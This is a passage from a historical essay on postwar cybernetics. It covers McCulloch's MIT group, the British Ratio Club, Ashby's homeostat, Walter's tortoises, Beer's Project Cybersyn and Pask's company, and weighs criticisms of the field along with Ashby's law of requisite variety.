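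Lettvin, who was probably Pitts's closest friend, dated Pitts's decline from the break. Malapi-Nelson adds that Pitts saw Wiener as the father he had never had, so the loss may well have hurt him badly. But Lettvin also admitted that none of Pitts's friends knew anything about his feelings, and Pitts had cut himself off from his family long before he met Wiener. He might have struggled in any case.

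### The frog's eye and later work

Lettvin, the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts published the group's best-known paper, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", in 1959, about eight years after the break. California State University, Long Beach's *Walter Pitts* describes it and a second paper on frog vision from 1960 as highly influential.

The experiments showed that a frog's eye does not send the brain a picture of the world, as Umpleby explains in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*. Some cells in the retina signal when a shadow passes over the frog, and others when a black speck moves across its view. The shadow may be a predator and the speck may be a fly, so the eye has already done some sorting before the signal reaches the brain.

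McCulloch had largely given up laboratory work. Lettvin says he was already bored with it by 1948, so the break cannot have been the main reason. He and William Kilmer spent five or six years modeling the reticular formation, a core of nerve cells that runs through the brainstem, and eventually simulated the model on a computer. McCulloch believed the reticular formation commits the whole animal to one activity at a time, such as fighting, fleeing, eating or sleeping. In the same laboratory, S. Winograd and J. D. Cowan worked out how a machine made of unreliable parts can still compute reliably. They spread each function over many parts, much as Shannon's codes add redundancy to protect a message from noise.

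### Whether MIT was a lost home

Oliver Selfridge, one of the young men in the group, thought the break had wrecked cybernetics. He said the man who had invented the idea was right there, but "there was no interaction at all with Norbert". Lettvin's memory of Wiesner's plans supports this view, since Lettvin described Wiener as essential to the centre they had all hoped for. Wiener died in 1964 without building such a centre.

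After the war Wiener helped get von Neumann an offer from MIT's mathematics department. Von Neumann used the offer to get money for his computer at Princeton, stayed there, and hired Bigelow as his chief engineer with Wiener's blessing. This happened before Wiener published his letter and years before he broke with McCulloch, so MIT might have failed to become the centre of the field even without the letter or the break.

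Wiener's refusal cost the field little money, because other cyberneticians did not follow his example. McCulloch's group worked in a military-funded laboratory, von Neumann took government money for his research, and the Pentagon later supported von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois. According to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, David Auerbach's 2017 book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the CIA created the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964 because it feared a "cybernetics gap". McCulloch remembered the motive differently, saying that he and his colleagues set up the society to forestall "the opportunists and the do-gooders".

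Wiener campaigned for peace and stayed on good terms with Soviet scientists during the McCarthy years. Malapi-Nelson raises the possibility that official suspicion of him spread to cybernetics. The CIA's interest in the subject suggests that any such suspicion did not stop the government from supporting it.

Wiener's break with McCulloch probably did more harm than his refusal of military money, even though the research continued. McCulloch's group had money, paid posts and younger colleagues, but it lacked a secure place in the university and a recognizable name. McCulloch called its main theme "experimental epistemology", and a reader could take the frog paper for ordinary neurophysiology. McCulloch had been a full professor at Illinois, but as a research associate in an electronics laboratory he was in a weaker position to found a department.

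Wiener had a permanent chair and was famous for the word cybernetics, so he might have helped with both problems, but he could hardly have raised the money for a centre. He refused military money, and the Rockefeller programme that had supported him ended in the year McCulloch arrived. Lettvin remembered a more modest role for him, teaching McCulloch mathematics and arguing with him, which needed no new funder. After the break, McCulloch lost interest in continuous processes, which Wiener could have taught him to analyse. By Dyson's account, Wiener gave up his hope of uniting cybernetics with biology.

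## British cybernetics from the Ratio Club to independent researchers

Biologists and cyberneticians got on better in London. In July 1949 John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases, wrote to a colleague that he knew about fifteen people who had had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book came out. He proposed that they hire a room about once a quarter, eat a simple meal for five shillings, and argue in front of a blackboard. The group became the Ratio Club, which met regularly until 1955. Nobody published its discussions, but Husbands and Holland reconstructed its history in *The Ratio Club* from letters, notebooks and interviews with surviving members. Most members went on to distinguished careers in older sciences, while the Britons who stayed with cybernetics had to find their own ways to fund it.

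### A club without professors

Bates was exaggerating a little about Wiener, but the British did have a start of their own. During the war most of the country's biologists worked on radar and communications and learned electronics. They came to see a radar set as a kind of artificial sense organ, and wondered whether nerves also had to pick a signal out of noise. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, argued in 1943 that the mind predicts events by building small models of the world, and that a machine could in principle do the same. He died in a road accident on the last day of the war in Europe, aged 31, and Bates's notes for the first meeting include the words "No Craik", underlined three times.

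Husbands and Holland credit Ashby with introducing the idea of the nervous system as a self-correcting device that relies on negative feedback in 1940, three years before Rosenblueth and colleagues. But Husbands and Holland (2012) later noted in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* that he was not yet writing explicitly about feedback, so his priority is open to argument.

The club had 21 members, all men, and most of them studied the brain. Bates balanced them with engineers and mathematicians, including Alan Turing, whose work in the 1930s laid the foundations of computer science. He invited no sociologists, which made the club narrower than the Macy group. He also kept out professors because he expected them to inhibit debate. In principle, any member who became a professor had to resign.

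McCulloch spoke at the Ratio Club's first meeting, on 14 September 1949, and disappointed nearly everyone. Later meetings went better. Philip Woodward, a mathematician who worked on radar, taught the biologists information theory. Turing spoke about how to educate a computer, and about how chemical reactions could produce patterns in a growing organism. Ashby circulated a list of 28 topics, including what reorganization would improve the Civil Service cybernetically. The last topic on an earlier version was the effect of alcohol on control and communication, "with practical work".

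The club had no patron like the Macy Foundation. Members from Bristol and Malvern had trouble covering their travel costs, and Woodward had to use part of his annual leave. By December 1951, at least half the members had missed each of the last three meetings. They agreed to meet only six or seven times a year and hear two papers each time, which helped. A small travel grant would probably have helped too.

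Ashby wanted to turn the club into a formal scientific society with a more open membership, and the others resisted. When he proposed admitting J. Z. Young, a professor of anatomy, D. A. Sholl protested. Sholl worked in Young's department and valued the club as a place where nobody had to be on his guard. His objection was understandable, but a closed circle of friends would age without the students that a society could have admitted.

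By 1955 careers and families left the Ratio Club's members less time, and cybernetics had become respectable, which took away some of the fun. Nine members came to a reunion in November 1958. They suggested some younger members, beginning with the psychologist Richard Gregory, but nothing came of it. Bates noted that Ashby had stayed away with "expressed lack of interest".

Husbands and Holland conclude that the club stopped meeting once it had served its purposes, which included bringing cybernetic ideas, and information theory in particular, into British biology. Members wrote 14 of the 22 full papers in the first issue of the *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, and seven became Fellows of the Royal Society. Both figures make the club look somewhat more successful than it was, because the issue contained the proceedings of a 1950 London symposium whose location favored the members,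 and Bates had picked very able people from the start.

Horace Barlow was a doctoral student at Cambridge when Bates sent him Shannon's papers with his invitation to the Ratio Club, and he later said that much of his work came out of the club's evening meetings. In 1953 he suggested that certain cells in the frog's retina act as fly detectors, six years before McCulloch's group published its more famous paper. By 1955 the club had probably served its purpose for biologists like Barlow, but it had done much less for anyone who hoped to make a living from cybernetics itself.

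### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester. In 1948 he built the homeostat in his spare time to show how a brain could adapt to a situation that nothing had prepared it for. He theorised that an organism changes its behaviour, more or less at random, until its vital quantities return to safe limits.

The machine had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's angle stood for one vital quantity, such as body temperature. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's angle, and the total current a unit received turned its magnet. So when Ashby pushed one magnet, the other three moved, and their movement acted back on the first. The units' electrical settings determined whether the swings died away or grew.

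So far this is ordinary feedback, as in the gun that overcorrects. Ashby added a second loop that changed the settings themselves:

1. While every magnet stays within its limits, the settings stay as they are.
2. When a magnet swings past its limit, a relay trips a switch in that unit.
3. The switch moves to a new setting, with a value that Ashby took from a table of random numbers.
4. If the magnet still goes out of bounds, the switch moves again. It stops only when the magnet stays within its limits.

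To demonstrate this, Ashby reversed one unit's connection by hand, which made the machine unstable. The magnets swung out of bounds, and the switches moved until they reached a combination of settings that made the machine stable again. Ashby called a system with this second loop ultrastable.

In 1947, before the homeostat existed, the Cambridge psychologist William Hick, who later joined the Ratio Club, told Ashby that he was not entirely happy with the claim that a long enough series of random changes would end in stability. Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof. The homeostat showed that the method could work with four units, but not how well it would work in anything the size of a brain.

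Each unit had 25 settings, so four units had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ten units would have about 95 trillion. A random search can still be quick if a large share of the combinations are stable. If one in ten is stable, the search needs about ten tries on average, but if only one in a million is stable, it needs about a million, which is more than an animal in danger has time for.

Ashby met similar objections when he showed his work to the Macy group in 1952. Pitts pointed out that a sequence of settings from a random table was no better than any other sequence. Ashby more or less agreed, saying he had used random numbers to show that the thing could be done that way. Bigelow doubted that the machine told anyone much about living things. "It may be a beautiful replica of something," he said, "but heaven only knows what."

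Ashby might have avoided building the machine. In 1946 Turing had advised him to simulate his ideas on the ACE, a computer Turing was helping to design at the government's National Physical Laboratory, and had offered to help. But the project stalled, Turing left it, and Ashby went on building hardware at the hospital. According to a story that Woodward thought might be apocryphal, a local engineering firm once rang Barnwood House to check that Dr Ashby was not a patient, after he ordered part of a later machine and specified random connections.

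### Walter's tortoises

Grey Walter, another club member, made fun of the homeostat's inactivity by calling it *Machina sopora*, roughly "sleepy machine". He called his own robots, better known as tortoises, *Machina speculatrix* because they seemed to explore. Walter worked at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where he was a leading researcher in electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity. He built the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949.

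Each of Walter's tortoises had three wheels under a shell, a light sensor, a touch sensor, one motor for driving and another for steering. An electronic circuit with two artificial nerve cells served as its nervous system. Walter wanted to show that complicated behaviour could arise from interactions among very few parts. When its battery ran low, a tortoise could steer by light to a recharging station. In front of a mirror, it flickered and jigged about in response to its own reflection. Walter argued that such behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness". But two artificial nerve cells were enough to produce it, so it seems to be poor evidence of self-awareness in animals too.

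The tortoises were a great public success and appeared in newsreels, on television and at the Festival of Britain in 1951. They were probably the first autonomous mobile robots, and similar research became prominent in artificial intelligence decades later. But few people looked after the machines. According to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*, the three from the Festival went to auction, and Elmer and Elsie probably went for scrap. Holland found the only known survivor in 1995 in Walter's son's basement in London.

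Walter earned his salary at a neurological institute, where he worked mainly on EEG. He discovered two kinds of brain wave and, with his colleague Harold Shipton, developed the first machine that mapped the brain's electrical activity. He could build tortoises because he had this job and, apparently, a good supply of surplus military electronics, but the job did not require him to train anyone in cybernetics. A road accident in 1970 left him with severe brain damage and effectively ended his career.

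### Stafford Beer's factory and Chile

Stafford Beer never belonged to the Ratio Club. He joined the army after one year as an undergraduate and left in 1949. Over the next two decades he worked in steel and publishing and had his own consulting firm. From 1970 until his death in 2002 he was an independent adviser to managers. He offered Ashby's ideas to employers and clients who wanted better management.

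Beer's first large plan was to give a factory a brain. Pickering's *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006) describes a trial at Templeborough Rolling Mills, which belonged to Beer's employer, United Steel. Every day clerks reduced figures such as the tons of material bought and the cash in the bank to twelve variables, six describing the state of the mill and six its economic surroundings. Beer wanted a machine like the homeostat to keep the two sets in balance, but nobody had yet built one that could, so the mill's managers did the balancing themselves.

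The missing machine had to satisfy Ashby's law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of states a system can take, and the law holds that a controller can succeed only if it has at least as much variety as its environment. A homeostat with 25 settings could keep its balance when connected to another with 25, but might fail against one with 50. A steel mill and its markets have far more. Computers were very expensive, so Beer looked for natural systems that already had the variety he needed. He tried to get water fleas to swallow iron filings so he could connect to them with magnets. He then tried to use a whole pond as a controller, and reported in 1962 that he tinkered with the tank "from time to time in the middle of the night". He never found a useful way to connect a living system to a factory.

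Beer then returned to human managers. In a 1972 book he set out his Viable System Model, which divided an organization into five levels modeled on the human nervous system. Production units ran themselves most of the time, as the heart and lungs do. The levels above them settled conflicts, moved resources, looked ahead and set the purpose of the whole. Information had to travel in both directions, and each level could veto the others' proposals.

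Beer had one chance to build such a system from the ground up. From 1971 to 1973 he worked on Project Cybersyn in Chile, where Salvador Allende's socialist government was trying to manage the national economy. He and his Chilean colleagues linked much of the country's industry by telex to a single computer in Santiago. One set of programs, Cyberstride, filtered the incoming figures, and another, CHECO, simulated the economy so that officials could try out decisions. An operations room was taking shape by 1973, but on 11 September that year General Pinochet overthrew the government. Some members of the team fled the country and others went to prison.

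Critics in Chile, Britain and the United States called Cybersyn technocratic. Beer replied that his design gave each part of the economy considerable autonomy. Pickering mostly agrees with Beer, but concedes that the same network could easily have carried one-way orders, and reports that some people in Chile hoped to use it that way after the coup. The coup came before anyone could find out which side was right. In *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*, an interview with Davenport (2021), Pickering said that Cybersyn "hardly got started", though he credited it with producing a group of management cyberneticians who are still active. Beer went back to consulting, and by the early 1980s his clients included banks, publishers and governments.

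### Gordon Pask's company

Gordon Pask encountered cybernetics as a student at Cambridge, where he read Wiener's book and began building machines with the physicist Robin McKinnon-Wood. In 1953 they and their wives, Elizabeth Pask and Sheila McKinnon-Wood, founded System Research Ltd, which became a non-profit organization in 1961. According to *About Gordon Pask* (2001), its clients included the US Army, Navy and Air Force, the British Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the Road Research Laboratory and the Social Science Research Council.

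One of the company's machines, the Self Adaptive Keyboard Instructor, trained people to use a keyboard and adapted to the learner. Pask also worked on the Fun Palace, a huge London building conceived in the early 1960s but never built. Its movable parts would have rearranged themselves to suit the people inside, or sometimes to prompt them to try something new.

Of the four men, Pask came closest to creating an institution for cybernetics. His company hired staff, took trainees and won contracts for more than two decades. Scott (2019), in *On Becoming a Cybernetician*, recalls six months there as a research assistant, which helped turn him from a psychology student into a cybernetician. But the company depended on winning new contracts, and it couldn't award degrees.

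### Range without successors

Andrew Pickering, a sociologist and historian of science, built his 2010 book *The Cybernetic Brain* around these four men, along with Gregory Bateson and the psychiatrist R. D. Laing. He argues that the British cyberneticians owed their range to being skilled amateurs whom no discipline held to account, so they could move from brains to factories to theatres. He thinks American cybernetics was grimmer because its founders tried so hard to be scientific. But he also writes, in a passage quoted in Carrigan's *Cybernetics and the dual-edged sword of disciplinarity*, that cybernetics could neither impose standards on research nor establish career paths, so newcomers had to improvise careers as the founders had. He told Davenport that the second generation had no jobs or obvious sources of funding, and called this a "very mundane reason" for the field's decline.

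The argument fits Beer and Pask well. It fits Ashby and Walter less well, because both held senior research posts and were amateurs only in the sense that nobody employed them to do cybernetics. Working outside a discipline probably gave Beer and Pask more intellectual freedom than a physiologist at Cambridge had, but they still depended on clients. Pask needed military and government contracts, and Beer had to sell his ideas to managers, so some of their work had to be what clients would buy.

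Pickering also chose his examples. In a later talk Pickering said that he had made up his own story of what these writers had in common, and that it left out some of their work. A review in boundary 2 online objects that his British tradition had relatively little influence even within cybernetics. The rest of the Ratio Club supports a different story. At least twelve of the 21 members became professors, despite Bates's rule, and Husbands and Holland list none of them as a professor of cybernetics. Six careers show the pattern:

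| Member | Position when the club began | Later professorship |
|---|---|---|
| Horace Barlow | Doctoral student, Cambridge | Physiology, Cambridge |
| John Pringle | Zoologist, Cambridge | Zoology, Oxford |
| John Westcott | Doctoral student, Imperial College | Control systems, Imperial College |
| Jack Good | British intelligence | Statistics, Virginia Polytechnic |
| Albert Uttley | Military radar establishment | Psychology, Sussex |
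| Donald MacKay | Doctoral student, King's College London | Communication and neuroscience, Keele |

These men could keep cybernetic ideas and still get their chairs. Westcott developed control theory and applied it to the economy, in models that the Treasury used. Hick, who never got a chair, used information theory to measure choices. Under Hick's law, the time a person takes to choose rises with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from four options to eight adds as much time as going from two to four. Psychologists could check this result and teach it without calling it cybernetics.

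Older disciplines also gave their members ways to find out when they were wrong. In 1951 MacKay, then a physicist, spent a year in McCulloch's laboratory testing McCulloch and Pitts's theory of how the brain recognizes shapes. The theory held that a rhythm in the brain scanned parts of the cortex, and MacKay's results refuted the details. McCulloch was pleased that the idea had been definite enough to test. Beer's model of the firm was much harder to test. A consultant could use it to diagnose a company's problems, but if the company recovered, nobody could easily tell whether the model was the reason.

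Two club members built groups that mixed biology and engineering. Uttley headed the Autonomics Division at the National Physical Laboratory, which studied machine intelligence and models of the brain, and MacKay founded the Department of Communication and Neuroscience at Keele University. Both groups had paid posts, so British cybernetics was not confined to spare rooms and private companies, but neither group had cybernetics in its name. Uttley also organized a 1958 symposium at the laboratory on the mechanization of thought. Clark (2002), in *Enclosing the Field*, finds that researchers largely ignored many of the ideas presented there until a generation later. One of the papers was among the first to consider genetic algorithms, which improve a program by a process like natural selection.

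Some young people did make careers in cybernetics, though they often needed help from abroad. McCulloch brought Alex Andrew, a doctoral student at Glasgow, to MIT in 1954, and Andrew later worked successfully in cybernetics and systems science, first in industry and then in universities. Jack Cowan went to MIT from Imperial College in 1958 and joined McCulloch's group two years later. Even Ashby, the best-known theorist among the British cyberneticians, had to leave Britain. When his career there ran into difficulties in 1960, he accepted von Foerster's offer of a professorship at Illinois.

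## Whether cybernetics was a science or a set of analogies

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), a textbook for biologists, made a bold version of the claim, common throughout cybernetics, that one theory could cover cells, brains, machines and societies. Critics suspected that this theory was mostly a collection of loose analogies, and some of the sharpest critics were cyberneticians or their close colleagues. If they were right, universities had a fair reason not to build departments around it.

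### One theory for all possible machines

Ashby wrote for people who thought they had to learn electronics and advanced mathematics before cybernetics, but he required only elementary algebra. He called cybernetics a theory of machines that studies ways of behaving. In his view, the theory did not depend on what a machine was made of or on the ordinary laws of physics. It covered any quantity that swings regularly back and forth, whether the position of a point on a wheel or a voltage in a circuit.

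Ashby compared cybernetics to geometry. Geometers once distrusted any shape they could not show in ordinary space, but they later studied a much wider range of spaces and now treat earthly shapes as special cases. Ashby wanted cyberneticians to study "all possible machines" in the same way, including those nobody had built. He pointed out that physicists find the theory of the massless spring useful, although no such spring exists.

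This approach changed the questions a biologist would ask. A biochemist might ask where a rabbit's egg gets the energy to grow. Ashby took the energy for granted and asked why the egg turns into a rabbit rather than a dog, a fish or a shapeless growth.

Ashby also promised a single vocabulary. Engineers described control mechanisms in terms of radio sets and hydraulic brakes, while anatomists described the cerebellum in the language of the dissecting room, so neither could easily see what the two had in common. He admitted that neither field could prove anything about the other's laws, though each could offer the other suggestions. Two pages later he hoped that cybernetics would provide the essential methods for attacking psychological, social and economic ills, which would require more than suggestions.

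The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in an online notebook he began in the 1990s, doubts that cybernetics has a subject of its own. He argues that a general study of abstract machines is the same thing as dynamics or the theory of computation. As for a narrower study of communication and control, he argues that animals, machines and societies work very differently in detail, and that the features they share, such as the need for a channel to carry information, are very general. In 2021 Shalizi called his verdict a little harsh, because he had assumed that everyone who needed these general ideas already had them.

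### Taylor on purpose

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definitions in the 1943 paper in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had explained purpose by feedback. The paper defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a still object would then show behaviour whenever other things moved around it.

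More seriously, Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. If a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, an observer who knows why people buy thermostats will call 20 degrees its goal. If the switch sticks, the furnace runs until the fuel is gone and the room ends up cold. The observer calls this a breakdown only because he knows what the owner wanted. Taylor also thought the idea was less new than it looked, since the philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

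In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that there seemed to be little in their earlier paper to which Taylor "does not emphatically object". Taylor granted that they had cleared up some difficulties but thought the fundamental ones remained.

The milestone objection is easy to answer, since a better definition could count only changes in the object itself. The problem about goals is harder. It weakens the claim that feedback explains what people mean by purpose, but it doesn't affect the work on oscillation. Wiener and Rosenblueth could calculate the rhythm of a cat's muscle without deciding whether the muscle had a goal. The comparison with a machine suggested which calculation to try, but they still needed measurements of how single pulses travelled through the nerves and muscle. They also found that the circuit came close to the engineers' linear equations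 only when they used the logarithm of the number of nerve impulses, and that the load on the muscle affected the rhythm much less than they had expected.

### Bigelow and the ball bearing

The 1943 paper had recommended studying what an object does but not its internal structure. Bigelow, who co-wrote it, was much less comfortable with this method when Ashby applied it to the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference in March 1952. Malapi-Nelson quotes much of their exchange. Ashby claimed that his machine restored its balance the same way an animal adapts to a threat. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that an ant searching a table for sugar was doing anything comparable. Ashby answered that observers had described random trying in difficult situations "from Paramecium upwards", and that he knew of no other way for an organism to find a favourable state.

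Bigelow asked why finding a balance by chance should count as learning. Ashby said he didn't think it mattered. When the zoologist J. Z. Young objected that learning must leave a system with new properties, Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. Bigelow agreed that it does, and Ashby replied that the homeostat also "behaves differently."

Bigelow described a box with a hole in the bottom and a ball bearing inside. If someone keeps banging the box, the ball will eventually fall through the hole, and Bigelow said this was a way of learning in Ashby's sense. Pitts thought the homeostat was "a bit better than that". McCulloch asked whether Shannon's mechanical mouse, which could learn to run one maze, was a learning device. Bigelow said it surely was, and McCulloch replied that the homeostat was one in just the same sense.

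Malapi-Nelson reads this as a victory for Ashby, who had made the cyberneticians accept what followed from their own principles. The victory seems rather thin, because nobody had said what separated the mouse from the ball bearing, and the group had mainly agreed on how to use a word. They could have asked whether the homeostat would solve the same problem faster the second time. It probably would not have, because it kept no record of its old settings once its switches moved to new ones.

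Ashby tried to do better with a larger machine, the Dispersive and Multistable System. Its neon tubes passed current only above a certain threshold, so that parts which had already adapted could stay as they were while others kept searching. He found the design too complicated to work out, so he decided to join the parts at random and trust his theory. When the machine had ten valves, he found it "exceedingly difficult to understand". He watched it for two years and never saw it settle into a stable pattern. He later concluded that a complex system needs some extra regulation built in, which animals get from natural selection. His theory of behaviour helped him very little in building the machine, although it described well what the machine should do.

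In his 1961 additions to *Cybernetics*, Wiener described a procedure that shows the same difficulty precisely. An engineer feeds the same random noise into an unknown device and into a set of circuits whose workings he knows. He multiplies each circuit's output by the device's output and uses the average of the product to set how much of that circuit to include in a combination. The combination behaves like the unknown device, although its internal structure "may be vastly different". This is enough for an engineer who needs a replacement part, but a physiologist wants to know which of the possible structures the animal has.

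### Information without meaning

Shannon's measure of information was one of the most exact ideas that cyberneticians used. It measures how uncertain a receiver is about which message a source will choose. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

A fair coin gives 1 bit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads gives none, because the result is never in doubt. Engineers need this number to work out how much capacity a channel must have. But by this measure, a page of random letters contains more information than a page of a good novel.

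Shannon and Wiener both knew that messages have meanings. Swann's *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution* explains that they left meaning out because it did not affect the engineering problem. Shannon thought "information" was the wrong word for his quantity but could not find a better one. By 1972 people were using the word in at least 39 senses. Ronald Day argues that Wiener and Warren Weaver, the Rockefeller Foundation officer who popularized Shannon's theory, pictured communication as a pipe, which helped them stretch the theory to cover language and society during the Cold War.

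In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked his colleagues whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with a short editorial, "The Bandwagon", in which he warned that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" (quoted in Noll, *Claude E. Shannon*). He added that the theory was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics and other social sciences, and that people had sold, and possibly oversold, the subject.

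"Not necessarily" was fair, because Hick's law was a successful use of the same measure in psychology. But someone who called a society an information system without saying what the messages were, or how likely each one was, had taken only the word from Shannon. The editorial was about information theory, but it had consequences for cybernetics too, because McCulloch had named the shift from energy to information as the Macy group's main finding.

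### Wiener on the study of society

Bateson and Mead urged Wiener to put much of his energy into social and economic problems. Wiener sympathized but declined, explaining in *Cybernetics* that his methods needed long runs of figures collected under nearly constant conditions. Economists had figures for steel, but the Bessemer process had changed the industry so much that he saw little use in combining figures from before and after it. He said the same of rubber before and after the motor car, and of venereal disease before and after the drug salvarsan.

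To halve a sampling error, a statistician needs four times as many independent observations, so an economist with 30 years of annual figures would need 120 years' worth. Very few industries stay the same for that long. Wiener compared the problem to widening a lens, which sharpens the image only if the glass is uniform all the way across.

He also thought that social scientists stood too close to what they studied. An astronomer cannot disturb a star by looking at it, but an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the market. He wrote of his friends who wanted to extend the methods of natural science to society that "from believing this necessary, they come to believe it possible."

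Wiener did not entirely follow his own advice. In the same chapter he wrote that small communities have a good deal of homeostasis, large ones have much less, and a market of ruthless players has none. He proposed measuring a group's autonomy by comparing the number of decisions that enter it from outside with the number made inside it. He did not apply this measure to any group or explain what would count as one decision. His remarks about village life are shrewd, but people could notice that neighbours restrain a cheat without knowing about feedback.

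Wiener also wrote to the political scientist Karl Deutsch that social systems and machines followed the "same grammar", although social systems were more complex. Swann reconciles these positions by saying that Wiener objected to social scientists using his mathematics but not his principles. That position is consistent, but it left social scientists with the part of cybernetics that was hardest to test.

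### The law of requisite variety

Ashby had a much better answer to the charge of loose analogy than the homeostat. His law of requisite variety, to which he gave a chapter of the 1956 textbook, is a theorem about any regulator at all. Imagine a regulator that meets one of six disturbances and can respond with one of three actions. The disturbance and the action together determine the outcome, shown here by a letter:

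| Disturbance | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | e |
| 2 | c | a | f |
| 3 | d | e | a |
| 4 | b | f | c |
| 5 | e | b | d |
| 6 | f | c | b |

The law assumes that no single action gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, so no letter appears twice in any column of the table.

The regulator must keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. It can produce outcome *a* for disturbances 1, 2 and 3 by using a different action each time. It cannot also produce *a* for a fourth disturbance, because it has already used all three actions and each action's column contains only one *a*. So three actions can bring at most three disturbances to the same outcome, and six disturbances must lead to at least two outcomes. Here the regulator can reach that minimum, with outcomes *a* and *b*.

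The same counting works for any numbers. If there are *D* disturbances and *R* actions, then

number of outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*.

With 12 disturbances and 3 actions, at least 4 outcomes remain. The regulator would need 12 actions to guarantee a single outcome. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the law can also be expressed in bits, Shannon's unit. The 12 disturbances amount to about 3.58 bits and the 3 actions to about 1.58, which leaves 2 bits, or 4 outcomes.

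The proof needs only counting, so it holds for any thermostat, liver or ministry that meets the assumption, whether or not they resemble each other. The law also rules out a regulator that can hold 12 such disturbances to one outcome with only three actions. It therefore meets the critics' demand for something firmer than an analogy.

The law is hard to apply in biology because it assumes that each disturbance needs its own response. Sweating cools the body whether the extra heat comes from the sun, a hot room or a long run, so one response deals with several disturbances. A biologist can keep the law by treating all three as a single disturbance, "too much heat", but must already know some physiology to group them correctly.

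An economist studying a central bank that sets one interest rate has a similar problem. She might count an oil shortage as one disturbance or as fifty, depending on which differences in the outcome she cares about. Once she has decided, she can use the law to calculate the minimum number of outcomes, but not to work out whether the bank will notice the shortage in time, which rate it should choose, or what harm that rate will do. The table lists every outcome in advance, whereas economists spend most of their effort finding out what the outcomes are.

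Grey Walter, who was not hostile to the field, complained that cybernetic theorems had rarely "predicted a novel effect or explained a mysterious one". Swann takes the remark from the historian Ronald Kline. The law of requisite variety is sound, but it does little to answer this complaint. Its main use is to check whether a plan relies on too few controls to do too much.

### Allies and borders

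*How to Be Universal* (Bowker, 1993) treats cybernetics' claim to universality as a strategy and studies the rhetoric that supported it. Sociologists of science call a person, laboratory or method an "obligatory passage point" when others cannot reach their own goals without going through it. Bowker describes cybernetics as a complementary form, a "distributed passage point". The phrase suggests a science that people could enter from many places at once, which fits the Macy group well.

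According to Pangaro and Temizel, Bowker finds three supports for cybernetics' claim to be universal: a new reading of history, a universal language and a new division of labour among the sciences. Wiener offered a new reading of history when he said that the first industrial revolution had depended on the transmission of energy and that a second would depend on information. Ashby's single vocabulary could have served as the universal language. Pangaro and Temizel, who are trying to revive the Macy meetings, object that Bowker's talk of "imperialist rhetoric" is too simple for so varied a field and ignores later cyberneticians' interest in ethics and the observer. Much of that later work came at or after the end of the period he studied, 1943 to 1970, so the objection only slightly weakens his account of the early years.

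A strategy like this attracts allies easily and requires little of them. A psychologist could describe a habit as a feedback loop and benefit from the prestige of wartime engineering without helping cybernetics get a building or a professorship.

Some of cybernetics' allies were also embarrassing. In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), Ronald Kline describes how cybernetics became both popular and diluted as it spread through the social sciences in the 1950s. According to Moritz Ingwersen's review of the book for the British Society for Literature and Science, many of the first-generation mathematicians and physical scientists in cybernetics responded with what sociologists call boundary work, arguing about who and what belongs in a science.

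The founders did not always agree on what belonged in cybernetics. L. Ron Hubbard, who later founded Scientology, used cybernetic ideas in Dianetics, his system of mental therapy. Wiener had his lawyer demand that the Dianetics Foundation stop using his name and remove him from its list of associate members. Shannon, who was strict about information theory in "The Bandwagon", thought highly of Hubbard and put him in touch with McCulloch. Wiener also complained that much of the public had taken his serious work for science fiction. Cybernetics had no professional body or examined degree, so he defended it mainly by writing letters.

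### Vagueness and departments

A review in Issues in Science and Technology summarizes Kline's view that cybernetics suffered from being too many things at once, among them a field of study, a philosophy, a theory of automation and a fad. The lack of a clear definition doesn't seem enough to explain why universities turned it down. Kline also compares cybernetics to operations research and materials science, two other postwar fields that grew up between older disciplines. American universities gave both fields departments, even though operations research covers anything from convoys to hospital queues and materials science includes metals, ceramics and plastics.

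Those fields had broad subjects, but outsiders could check their results. An airline could ask a graduate in operations research for a cheaper schedule and compare the costs. A manufacturer could put a new alloy under load and see when it broke. Neither needed a satisfactory definition of the field to judge the work.

Cybernetics included work that engineers could test, such as predictors, stable control systems and efficient codes. But they mostly taught these in electrical engineering, which made it harder to argue for a separate cybernetics department. People kept using the name for broad comparisons between brains, machines and societies, which were more exciting but much harder to test.

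The vagueness of cybernetics probably did it some harm, mainly because there was no specific job that employers would hire its graduates to do. It also made the training very long. Wiener wanted newcomers to learn mathematics, physics and engineering, and to become well acquainted with the techniques of biology, psychology and medicine. A student could have started a career in any one of these fields much sooner.

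## General systems theory as a parallel movement

While the Macy group debated nerve nets, the Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy was promoting a rival science of organisms, machines and societies, which he called general system theory. It soon had a society, a yearbook and the support of an institute, but like cybernetics it gained few university departments. Comparing the two is therefore a way to test some explanations for what happened to cybernetics.

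### Open systems
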